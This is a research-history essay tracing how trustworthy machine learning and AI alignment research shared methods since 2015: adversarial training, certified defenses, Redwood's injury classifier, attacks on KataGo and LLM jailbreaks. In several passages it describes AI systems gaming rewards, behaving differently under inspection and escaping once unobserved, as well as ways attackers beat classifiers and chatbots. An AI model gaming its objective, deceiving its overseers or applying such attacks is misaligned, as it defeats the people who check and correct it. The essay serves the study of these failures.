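# Trustworthy machine learning and AI alignment research: shared origins, borrowed methods and separate paths since 2015

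## What were the two research programs, and where did their border lie?

Trustworthy machine learning and AI alignment research both study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Both research programs deal mainly with machine learning, which means fitting a computer program (a "model") to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Trustworthy machine learning aims to make those models fair, robust, explainable and private as well as accurate. Alignment research aims to make AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue the aims that their designers or users intend. Even in 2016, the two programs were poorly described by the common shorthand that the first deals with the harms of present systems and the second with the dangers of future ones. That year, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed the problems they would treat as AI safety and those they would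 leave to neighboring fields.

### Several literatures, one adjective

Fairness research studies whether a model's decisions treat people equitably, often by comparing social groups. For example, a model that a company uses to sort job applications might mark down women. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone picks the input to make it fail. Graffiti on a stop sign, for instance, can make an image classifier mistake it for something else. Explainability research tries to explain a model's output in a way people can follow. Someone refused a bank loan may want to know whether the reason was their income or their address, and a common kind of explanation scores each item on the application form by its influence on the decision.

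*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) opened with the recruiting and stop-sign cases and grouped all three subjects under the word "trustworthy", which came from computer security. The US National Academies published *Trust in Cyberspace* in 1999, the National Science Foundation began a series of funding programs on trust in 2001, and Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" in January 2002. By 2020, according to Wing, "trustworthy" meant reliable, safe, secure, private, available and usable. For AI systems, Wing added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and the ethical collection and use of data, and left the list open-ended.

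This list is partly miscellaneous, but Wing also gave it a common form. Engineers who verify ordinary software try to prove E, M ⊨ P, which means that in environment E, program M satisfies property P (for instance, "this program never deadlocks"). For a learned model, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D is both the data on hand and the data the model will meet later. Robustness is then a P that must hold under small changes to the input or, better, under changes that matter for the task, such as rotating or darkening a picture. Fairness is a P that must hold for this year's job applicants and next year's. Wing acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Some reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one another, and it may never be possible to formalize transparency or ethics.

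Policymakers took up the word "trustworthy" at about the same time. In 2019 the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), the group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, which it turned into checklists a year later.

Whether any of this amounted to a single field is doubtful. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) searched the titles and abstracts of about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all taken from a risk framework by the US standards agency, NIST. They found at least one term in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent, but 88 percent of those papers contained only one. The terms also often meant something else. They reviewed the 50 most cited papers of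 2021 for each term and found that about half of the "safety" papers were about using AI to make something else safer, such as a construction site. Nearly two thirds of the "bias" papers concerned the harmless technical kind that a learning algorithm needs to work. Probasco and colleagues wrote that trustworthy AI did not count as a research area, although explainable AI had become one.

By then conferences were listing more of the topics that the label covers. In 2019 the keywords offered to authors submitting to AAAI, a large general AI conference, included two of these terms, explainability and security. By 2021 they included ten. In 2023 the International Conference on Machine Learning invited papers on "Trustworthy Machine Learning" and gave accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples. AI ethics researchers, who publish largely at the FAccT and AIES conferences,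 use the term more broadly. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from those two venues, treats trustworthiness as depending on the institutions and culture around a system as well as on the system. Calling the work of 2016 a trustworthy machine learning program therefore applies a later name to several literatures that were growing side by side.

### Alignment turns to machine learning

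Alignment research began with a worry about machines that did not exist. In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, released a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), they expected progress in AI to eventually produce "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for systems that outdo the best human brains in practically every field. For this to go well, they argued, somebody has to work out how to make an agent pursue the goals people give it, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates when its programmers want to correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

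The work that followed from this was abstract. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed four topics under the design of reliable agents, including decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty (how far to believe a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and the reasoning of agents that improve themselves. Most of this work did not depend on whether the agent was a neural network.

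A broader document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), came out of a 2015 conference and supplied the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Its short-term priorities included unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, along with four technical subjects: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security and control. Its long-term priorities shared headings with the short-term ones, starting with verification, but concerned systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks or rewrite themselves.

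Russell and colleagues' account of validity covers both programs. A proof about an agent, they wrote, has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". An agent that passes can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. In Wing's notation, much of trustworthy machine learning tries to show that a model has property P on data D, while alignment researchers typically fear that P itself is wrong. The split is not clean, since fairness researchers argue constantly about which P to want, but it explains much of how work was divided between the two programs.

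MIRI moved toward machine learning in May 2016, when it announced that half of its team would study what follows if techniques like those of present-day machine learning succeed in producing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas (MIRI, 2016). Some of the eight problems on its new list would have been familiar to any machine learning researcher. One was to build a classifier that detects when its training data don't settle how to classify a case. For example, if every training photo with a tank shows a cloudy day and every photo without one shows a sunny day, the classifier should stop and ask when it is given a photo of a tank in sunshine. Another was to build agents that avoid large side effects, so that a machine building a house for a homeless family does not tear down nearby houses for materials.

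MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the full agenda in July and put its share of research time at about half. In the agenda, Taylor (2016) and three co-authors wrote that the larger machine learning community was already showing interest in many of the eight areas. The personal links were also close. The May announcement credits Paul Christiano and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky with seeding many of the ideas, and thanks Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussion. A month later, Christiano, Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two co-authors.

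The vocabulary has since changed so much that it no longer marks the border. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses the label "task reliability" for one current usage, in which a system counts as aligned if it dependably carries out users' tasks. This usage does not involve superintelligence. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), meanwhile, gives "aligning AI to human values" as the general goal of trustworthy AI, with fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty as its main parts. The problems that researchers listed for themselves are a better guide to the border.

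### The border in 2016

Many AI researchers of the time wanted the border to lie between short-term and long-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ariel Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute podcast, described watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing researchers insist repeatedly that talks should stick to short-term issues. But when these researchers described their own work, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which Conn regarded as problems for advanced AI as well.

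This is one listener's impression, and the listener worked for an organization that wanted people to take long-term risks seriously. The keyword counts by Probasco and colleagues are also a reason not to infer much from shared words, since control of a driverless car and control of a superintelligence may have little in common beyond the word. Still, the anecdote suggests that the quarrel was at least partly about motive, and that the speakers disagreed less about the subject matter than they thought.

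Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) made the same point in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with turning the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. That is right, but Amodei described a second source in the interview that Conn published. Amodei had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, and had also wanted to bring together a machine learning literature on failures that was scattered across largely unrelated papers.

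"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Amodei and colleagues sorted five problems by where in the process the mistake occurs and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because its objective doesn't cover vases (negative side effects). A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes may disable its vision so that it sees none (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to consult often. A robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers (scalable oversight). Lastly, the objective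 may be right but the learning may go wrong. A robot experimenting with mopping should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

The discussion of side effects is an example of the newer material. One approach is to subtract from the reward a penalty for change, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the world and some initial state. An agent with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make and changes that happen by themselves. A better version compares the future under the agent's plan with the future in which the agent does nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't really passive. Amodei and colleagues offered these as preliminary ideas, since little earlier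 work existed on side effects or reward hacking.

For safe exploration and distribution shift, by contrast, the literature was too large for them to review in full. On distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, they drew on anomaly detection, transfer learning and econometrics. They proposed an experiment in which a speech recognizer would be trained on a standard dataset and its confidence would have to stay accurate on noisy and accented speech. The safety agenda thus included mainstream machine learning from the start.

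Everyday failures of the kind that fairness researchers study were also part of the motivation. Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum, about speech recognizers that did well on unaccented American speakers and terribly on accented ones, and about a Google photo system that labeled people of color as gorillas. He attributed the second failure, a textbook case of unfairness, to a fault in the classifier combined with a fault in the training data.

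Amodei and colleagues nevertheless left fairness out of their five problems. Near the end of the paper they listed it among six "related problems in safety": privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each gets a question or two and some citations. The question for fairness is how to make sure machine learning systems don't discriminate, and its six references include "Fairness through Awareness", a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that helped found the field. A footnote distinguishes security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, from abuse, where an adversary uses a system to attack others. The list closes with the hope of "fruitful intersection" between these topics and the five problems.

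The definition of an accident explains why security and abuse were excluded, since both involve a person who wants to do harm and an accident does not. It doesn't explain the exclusion of fairness, because an employer who wanted a good recruiting tool and got one that marks down women has had an accident in the paper's sense. Fairness seems to have been left out because other people were already working on it. Amodei and colleagues declared their strong support for that work and turned to what they called another class of problem, a framing that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized.

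### What had crossed by 2021

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented a revised list. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The 2021 paper defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and "long-tail" (rare but extreme) risks, and divided it into four parts.

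Robustness covers highly unusual events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means detecting anomalies, getting models to report their confidence accurately and honestly, and searching models for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off) or unknown capabilities. Alignment, now one of four parts, deals with objectives that are hard to specify, hard to optimize or easy to game. Systemic safety uses machine learning to protect a system's surroundings, for example by defending computer networks or improving the forecasts political leaders rely on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes the earlier agenda as concentrating on alignment and robustness, and the later one as adding monitoring and systemic effects.

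In the table, "outside" means that the authors named a subject as related work and left it to others.

| Subject | 2016 agenda | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or gamed objectives | Inside, as side effects and reward hacking | Inside, under alignment |
| Distribution shift | Inside | Inside, under robustness |
| Safe exploration | Inside | No heading of its own |
| Attacks on models | Outside, as "security" | Inside, under robustness and monitoring |
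| Malicious use | Outside, as "abuse" | Partly inside: detecting misuse, defending networks |
| Transparency | Outside | Partly inside: inspecting models for hidden functions |
| Fairness | Outside | Outside, though named as a value for AI to learn |
| Privacy | Outside | Outside |
| Policy | Outside | Outside, though "integral to safe deployment" |

Research on attacks moved furthest between the two programs, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues considered a second kind of attacker besides humans. If one neural network scores how good an outcome is and another system learns to maximize that score, training rewards the second system for finding inputs that the first scores wrongly, much as a human attacker searches for adversarial examples. On this view, robustness is part of getting the objective right. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted robustness researchers to study a wider range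 of attacks. Most existing work limited the attacker to tiny changes (perturbations with a small ℓₚ norm), but malware only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to resemble any harmless file.

There is also a simpler reason for the change in the table: robustness researchers helped write the agenda. Its reference list includes Dan Hendrycks's own papers on corrupted images, unfamiliar inputs and natural adversarial examples, and Nicholas Carlini's work with David Wagner on attacking neural networks. The change therefore reflects robustness researchers bringing their subject into safety at least as much as safety researchers adopting it.

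The purpose of transparency changed as it became part of safety research. In 2016, the question was how anyone can understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing. By 2021, the people who needed to understand were mostly the operators, who had to find a planted backdoor or a dangerous capability before it did damage. This version of transparency did not cover loan applicants who want to know why they were refused. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that a future model might learn to behave differently under inspection, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

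Hendrycks and colleagues expressed strong support for policy, privacy, fairness and ethics but still placed them outside their scope, in almost exactly the same way as had been done in 2016. For fairness research, they cited a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, which defined a group fairness criterion, a rule that compares a model's error rates across social groups. Their agenda also mentions fairness under alignment, where it is listed with wellbeing and "people getting what they deserve" as one of the human values that future systems might learn, but that discussion does not use Hardt, Price and Srebro's criterion.

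## What did alignment research take from work on adversarial examples?

Alignment researchers took a training method from work on adversarial examples, and the practice of judging a model by its worst-case performance instead of its average. They also changed what counted as an attack or a failure, which made the problem harder. A prominent early attempt to solve it, a 2022 project on a text model, fell well short of its goal.

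### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail. Spammers produced them long before the term existed, for instance by misspelling words that filters looked for. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues, and separately Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed how to compute such inputs for image classifiers. The changes Szegedy's group made to images were often invisible, and an image that fooled one network often fooled others with a different design or training data.

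Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even linear classifiers, the simplest kind, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Some researchers had blamed the vulnerability on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and weights that average 0.1 in size, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.03. The attacker adds 0.03 where the weight is positive and subtracts 0.03 where it is negative. Each change raises the score by 0.003 on average, so together they raise it by 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.1.

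In general, the shift is εmn, where ε is the largest allowed change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a picture with 100,000 pixel values and weights of the same size, the shift could therefore be 300, although no single pixel changes more than before.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build deep networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, exploits this near-linearity. It calculates for each pixel whether raising or lowering the value would increase the network's error, then moves the pixel in that direction by a fixed amount, ε. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one network misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People can still read such digits easily.

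The attack takes so little computation that Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. They trained the network on ordinary digits and on digits altered to fool its current version, with equal weight on each. This procedure, adversarial training, cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 percent or more.

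### A worst case inside the training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this recipe a precise form:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from S, the set of allowed changes. In their experiments the attacker could change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. L is the loss, which is larger the worse the network's answer is. The inner "max" gives the loss under the most damaging allowed change to a picture. E averages this worst-case loss over the pictures and labels the network is likely to meet, and the outer "min" is training, which adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

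Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves the picture back into S whenever it leaves. They restarted this attack 100,000 times on single pictures and it kept ending at similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best networks still correctly classified 89 percent of MNIST digits and 46 percent of the small color photographs in CIFAR10, a harder dataset.

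If the loss is small for every δ in S, by definition no allowed attack can succeed. But an attack algorithm only finds a bad change, which may not be the worst one. Certified defenses are meant to close this gap by computing an upper limit on the loss that holds for every change in S. One way is to replace the set of outputs that an attacker could cause with a larger, simpler set that is easier to check. If even the larger set contains no wrong answer, no attack within S can succeed. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang developed one such method, and Eric Wong and Zico Kolter another. A loose limit may fail to certify pictures that are safe, and a certificate gives no protection against changes outside S.

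### Defenses that did not last

Most defenses had no certificates, and many of them soon failed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, later joined by Anish Athalye, attacked published defenses with methods designed for each one. By July 2018 they had shown that 18 defenses were less robust than originally reported, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018).

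Defenses commonly had a fault that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called obfuscated gradients. The defense made the network's gradients useless, so an attack that followed them got stuck, but the harmful inputs still existed and an attacker could find them another way. Gilmer and colleagues described a warning sign of this. If a defense seems to do better against an attacker who knows everything about the network than against one who knows little, the evaluation must be incomplete, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. They did not expect a simple fix, because measuring robustness to small changes exactly is NP-hard in general (no known method is fast in every case). Eight years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still regarded even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

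Gilmer and colleagues' main objection was that research on slightly altered pictures had little to do with security. More than fifty recent papers assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need a change nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who pirate pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture to get past automatic filters, and their viewers don't mind the cropping.

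An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses raised the error rate on ordinary pictures and so made this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken with the kind of attack it was designed to resist. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across a digit also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

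Gilmer and co-authors, including Ian Goodfellow, wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, and that this had not happened. Goodfellow partly dissented, arguing that a model's overall error rate is not all that matters for security, because an error that an attacker can find easily and repeat at will is worse than one that occurs at random. This seems right and is a reason to keep studying attacks, but it doesn't justify assuming that attackers will keep their changes small.

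### From small changes to any input

Alignment researchers had their own reason to drop that assumption. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued that a powerful system that fails catastrophically might do irreversible damage very quickly. Good average performance on the training data is therefore not enough, and developers need to ensure that the system never fails too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs. He considered the difficulty of ensuring this one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing kinds of machine learning might prove impossible.

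Christiano discussed three families of techniques: adversarial training, verification (the approach behind certified defenses) and transparency, which means looking inside the model. He cited Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's paper as an example of adversarial training and a paper on certified defenses as an example of verification. He wrote that none of the proposals were new and that he was an outsider to these areas.

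Christiano wanted the techniques to prevent a different kind of failure. He separated benign failures, in which a model is merely incompetent, from malign ones, in which it uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and aimed to eliminate only the malign ones. This goal is more modest than Mądry's in that mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't count, but it is far more ambitious overall in the inputs it covers, because S now contains every input that the system could ever meet. There is also no fixed label y to show when the system has failed, so Christiano relied on an overseer that can recognize a catastrophic output, ideally one much smarter than the model being trained. He hoped to build this overseer by "amplification", which roughly means getting many copies of a weaker model to work together on questions too hard for one.

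Each technique has a weakness in this setting. In adversarial training, the attacker may miss some failures. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years. Many more situations will also arise in deployment than in any training run. Verification avoids the search but needs a formal definition of catastrophe, which nobody can write down. Robustness researchers had avoided this problem by fixing S and y in advance.

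Christiano argued for transparency with a thought experiment in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might solve every test problem correctly, but only because they expect to die otherwise, and they would behave very differently once they saw a chance to escape. The aliens might discover this by reading the humans' thoughts, but not by watching them work. Christiano also warned against training away the problems that transparency tools find, because doing so repeatedly could remove the failures that people can understand and leave the rest.

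Evan Hubinger developed one of these ideas at OpenAI, with Christiano as mentor, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Inner alignment concerns whether a trained model pursues the goal it was trained on. Hubinger wanted models that behave acceptably on every input. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe a kind of situation instead of constructing the harmful input in full, and the overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave there. This matters for situations that nobody can stage in training, such as one in which the model really has gained control of its data center.

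Robustness researchers were moving in the same direction, and some of the same people were involved. In September 2018, two months after Gilmer's critique, five researchers at Google Brain, including Carlini and Goodfellow, published *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* with Christiano (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed a contest in which a model labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. An attacker with the model's code and weights may submit any picture, and wins if every human judge agrees that it shows one of the two and the model confidently gives the other label. The model may abstain on any of the attacker's pictures, but it must correctly label at least 80 percent of a set of ordinary pictures. The first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

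Brown and colleagues argued that never making confident mistakes would protect a model against accidents as well as attacks. Their contest shares the main features of Christiano's problem, an unlimited S and a human overseer instead of a fixed label, but it does not involve a catastrophe.

### A filter for injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training on a problem of this kind. Daniel Ziegler, who led the paper, explained the reasoning in the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he divided alignment into two difficulties: judging whether a system's outputs are good, and preventing rare catastrophes. The project dealt with the second, so it needed a "catastrophe" that anyone could recognize, and the team chose physical injuries to characters in stories.

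*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophic failure.

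The classifier's initial training data consisted of 166,210 story snippets, about 10 percent of which contained injuries. Three rounds of attacks followed, with retraining after each. Contractors wrote examples by hand to fool the classifier, and 1,492 of these went into training. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the handwritten examples to produce 12,514 more. Contractors then made another 4,904 with an editing tool. Using a technique from explainability research, the tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. It also suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

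Adversarial training about doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. But performance on ordinary text did not visibly improve. In a test of 100,033 snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of those.

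These numbers are low mainly because the team set a very strict threshold. The system threw out any sentence it estimated had more than a roughly 0.2 percent chance of describing an injury, which removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences. According to human raters, this hardly affected the quality of the stories. The test also had little power to show an improvement because there were only two failures to begin with.

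A contractor could beat the filter in 26 minutes, so it was still far from never failing. Ziegler acknowledged this in September 2022, four months after the paper, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Ziegler wrote that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the rate of random failures nor eliminated the most blatant ones. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the final classifier gave a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury.

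Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Most of those examples were borderline cases, because the instructions rewarded low scores rather than severe injuries. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Given these mistakes, Ziegler did not think the project proved that the method can't work.

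The most important concession for alignment was that, in this task, a classifier may let an injury through simply because it failed to understand the sentence. In Christiano's terms, that failure is benign. A larger model would have done better, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from it. Ziegler wanted future projects to use tasks in which only a competent model can cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking into a data center.

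### Does capability bring robustness?

Redwood's classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited capability. Sufficiently capable systems might therefore be robust without special effort. The board game Go is a good test of this, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against themselves.

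Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check which moves KataGo's network would favor in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

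The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Its strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

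KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of practice games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again, taking 47 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, by then with over twice as much adversarial training. It reduced the old adversary's win rate to zero, but further training of the adversary raised the rate to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the defense's computation. The second was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, beat the final defender in 81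 percent of games. The third was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, to test whether the old type caused the weakness. It lost 78 percent of games to a version of the same attack.

The defenses helped, but they did not generalize. When the defender from the nine-round contest searched eight times as many positions per move, the new adversary's win rate dropped from 81 to 4 percent, although another adversary, trained for longer, won 42 percent of games even against much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack requires few resources. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practiced on but then lost to rings of a slightly different shape, which a human player finds no harder. Ziegler had a similar suspicion about the injury classifier.

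Wang and colleagues noted that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other respects, robustness should be easier to achieve in Go, since the attacker can only make legal moves and the defender is superhuman. The results are therefore strong evidence that capability alone does not make a system robust, though it may still help. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers worked on both Go studies, reported that larger language models gained little robustness from size alone, but clearly did better than smaller ones after both were adversarially trained.

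### The evidence for influence

Citations document the influence of robustness research on alignment research. When Ziegler and colleagues introduce adversarial training in their 2022 alignment experiment, they cite Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper on image classifiers alongside an updated version of Christiano's post and a later post by Hubinger. They also cite "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" for the idea of allowing any input, and they state in their acknowledgments that Christiano originally proposed the project. A shared interest in worst cases would not be enough to prove this influence. As Mądry and colleagues noted, the min-max formula goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and Christiano's worry began with the damage that powerful systems might do, not with misread digits.

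Ziegler and colleagues described their use of human attackers as most similar to earlier work by Emily Dinan and colleagues, who had people try to fool a classifier for offensive language and then retrained it on the results. The project therefore borrowed its method partly from ordinary language-processing researchers with no stated interest in catastrophe. Alignment research mainly contributed the reason for demanding a failure rate near zero.

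Some researchers belonged to both groups, such as Steinhardt and Carlini, who helped write the 2021 safety agenda. Alexander Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), begins with altered images and ends with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Of the ideas they took from this work, alignment researchers reinterpreted the attacker most thoroughly. Gilmer and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. Alignment researchers applied this to training itself. The 2021 agenda, for example, warns about systems that learn to exploit the model scoring them. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) adds that the "adversary" here can be a fairly stupid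 optimization process.

By 2024 work on adversarial examples was also taking ideas from alignment research. The nine-round contest in Go had used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggested relaxed adversarial training as one way to find attacks with less computation, and cited Christiano and Hubinger for it.

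## What changed when the systems under attack became language models?

Developers train chatbots to answer most requests and to refuse some, such as requests for help in making a nerve agent. A jailbreak gets the chatbot to answer one of those anyway. That makes it an adversarial example, because someone chose the input to make the model fail. It is also an alignment failure, because the model does something its developer tried to train it not to do. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, called the overlap "adversarial alignment". They defined it as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone manipulates its input. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

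The training that these attacks try to defeat came largely from alignment research. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach models to refuse requests. RLHF fits a reward model to human preference judgments and trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues published an early version of the method in 2017.

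Jailbreaks also avoid a flaw in Redwood's injury project, where failures could come from simple misunderstanding, because a chatbot has to understand a request for a weapon to answer it usefully. But a jailbreak is not a malign failure in Christiano's sense, since the harmful intent is the user's. The 2016 agenda had set aside both security and abuse, and jailbreaking typically involves both, since the user attacks the system in order to abuse it.

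In 2023, researchers who had spent years attacking image classifiers turned to chatbots. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues published "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" that year. Schwinn and colleagues cite it for the view that automated attacks on language models did poorly because the search algorithms were weak, so the failures were no evidence that the models were robust. Andy Zou and colleagues showed the same year that attacks computed on open models, whose weights anyone can download, also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Szegedy's altered images had transferred between networks in the same way. Some companies soon updated their models to resist these attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether they had fixed the underlying weakness or only hidden it.

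Robey's dissertation shows how closely work on image classifiers and work on language models were connected. In an early chapter, the attacker may change each pixel of a CIFAR10 photograph by at most 8/255. The last three chapters present a jailbreak attack, a defense, and JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 behaviors that a model should refuse. The attack took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a working jailbreak. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who had developed certified defenses for image classifiers, served on the dissertation committee.

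### From 8/255 to "never"

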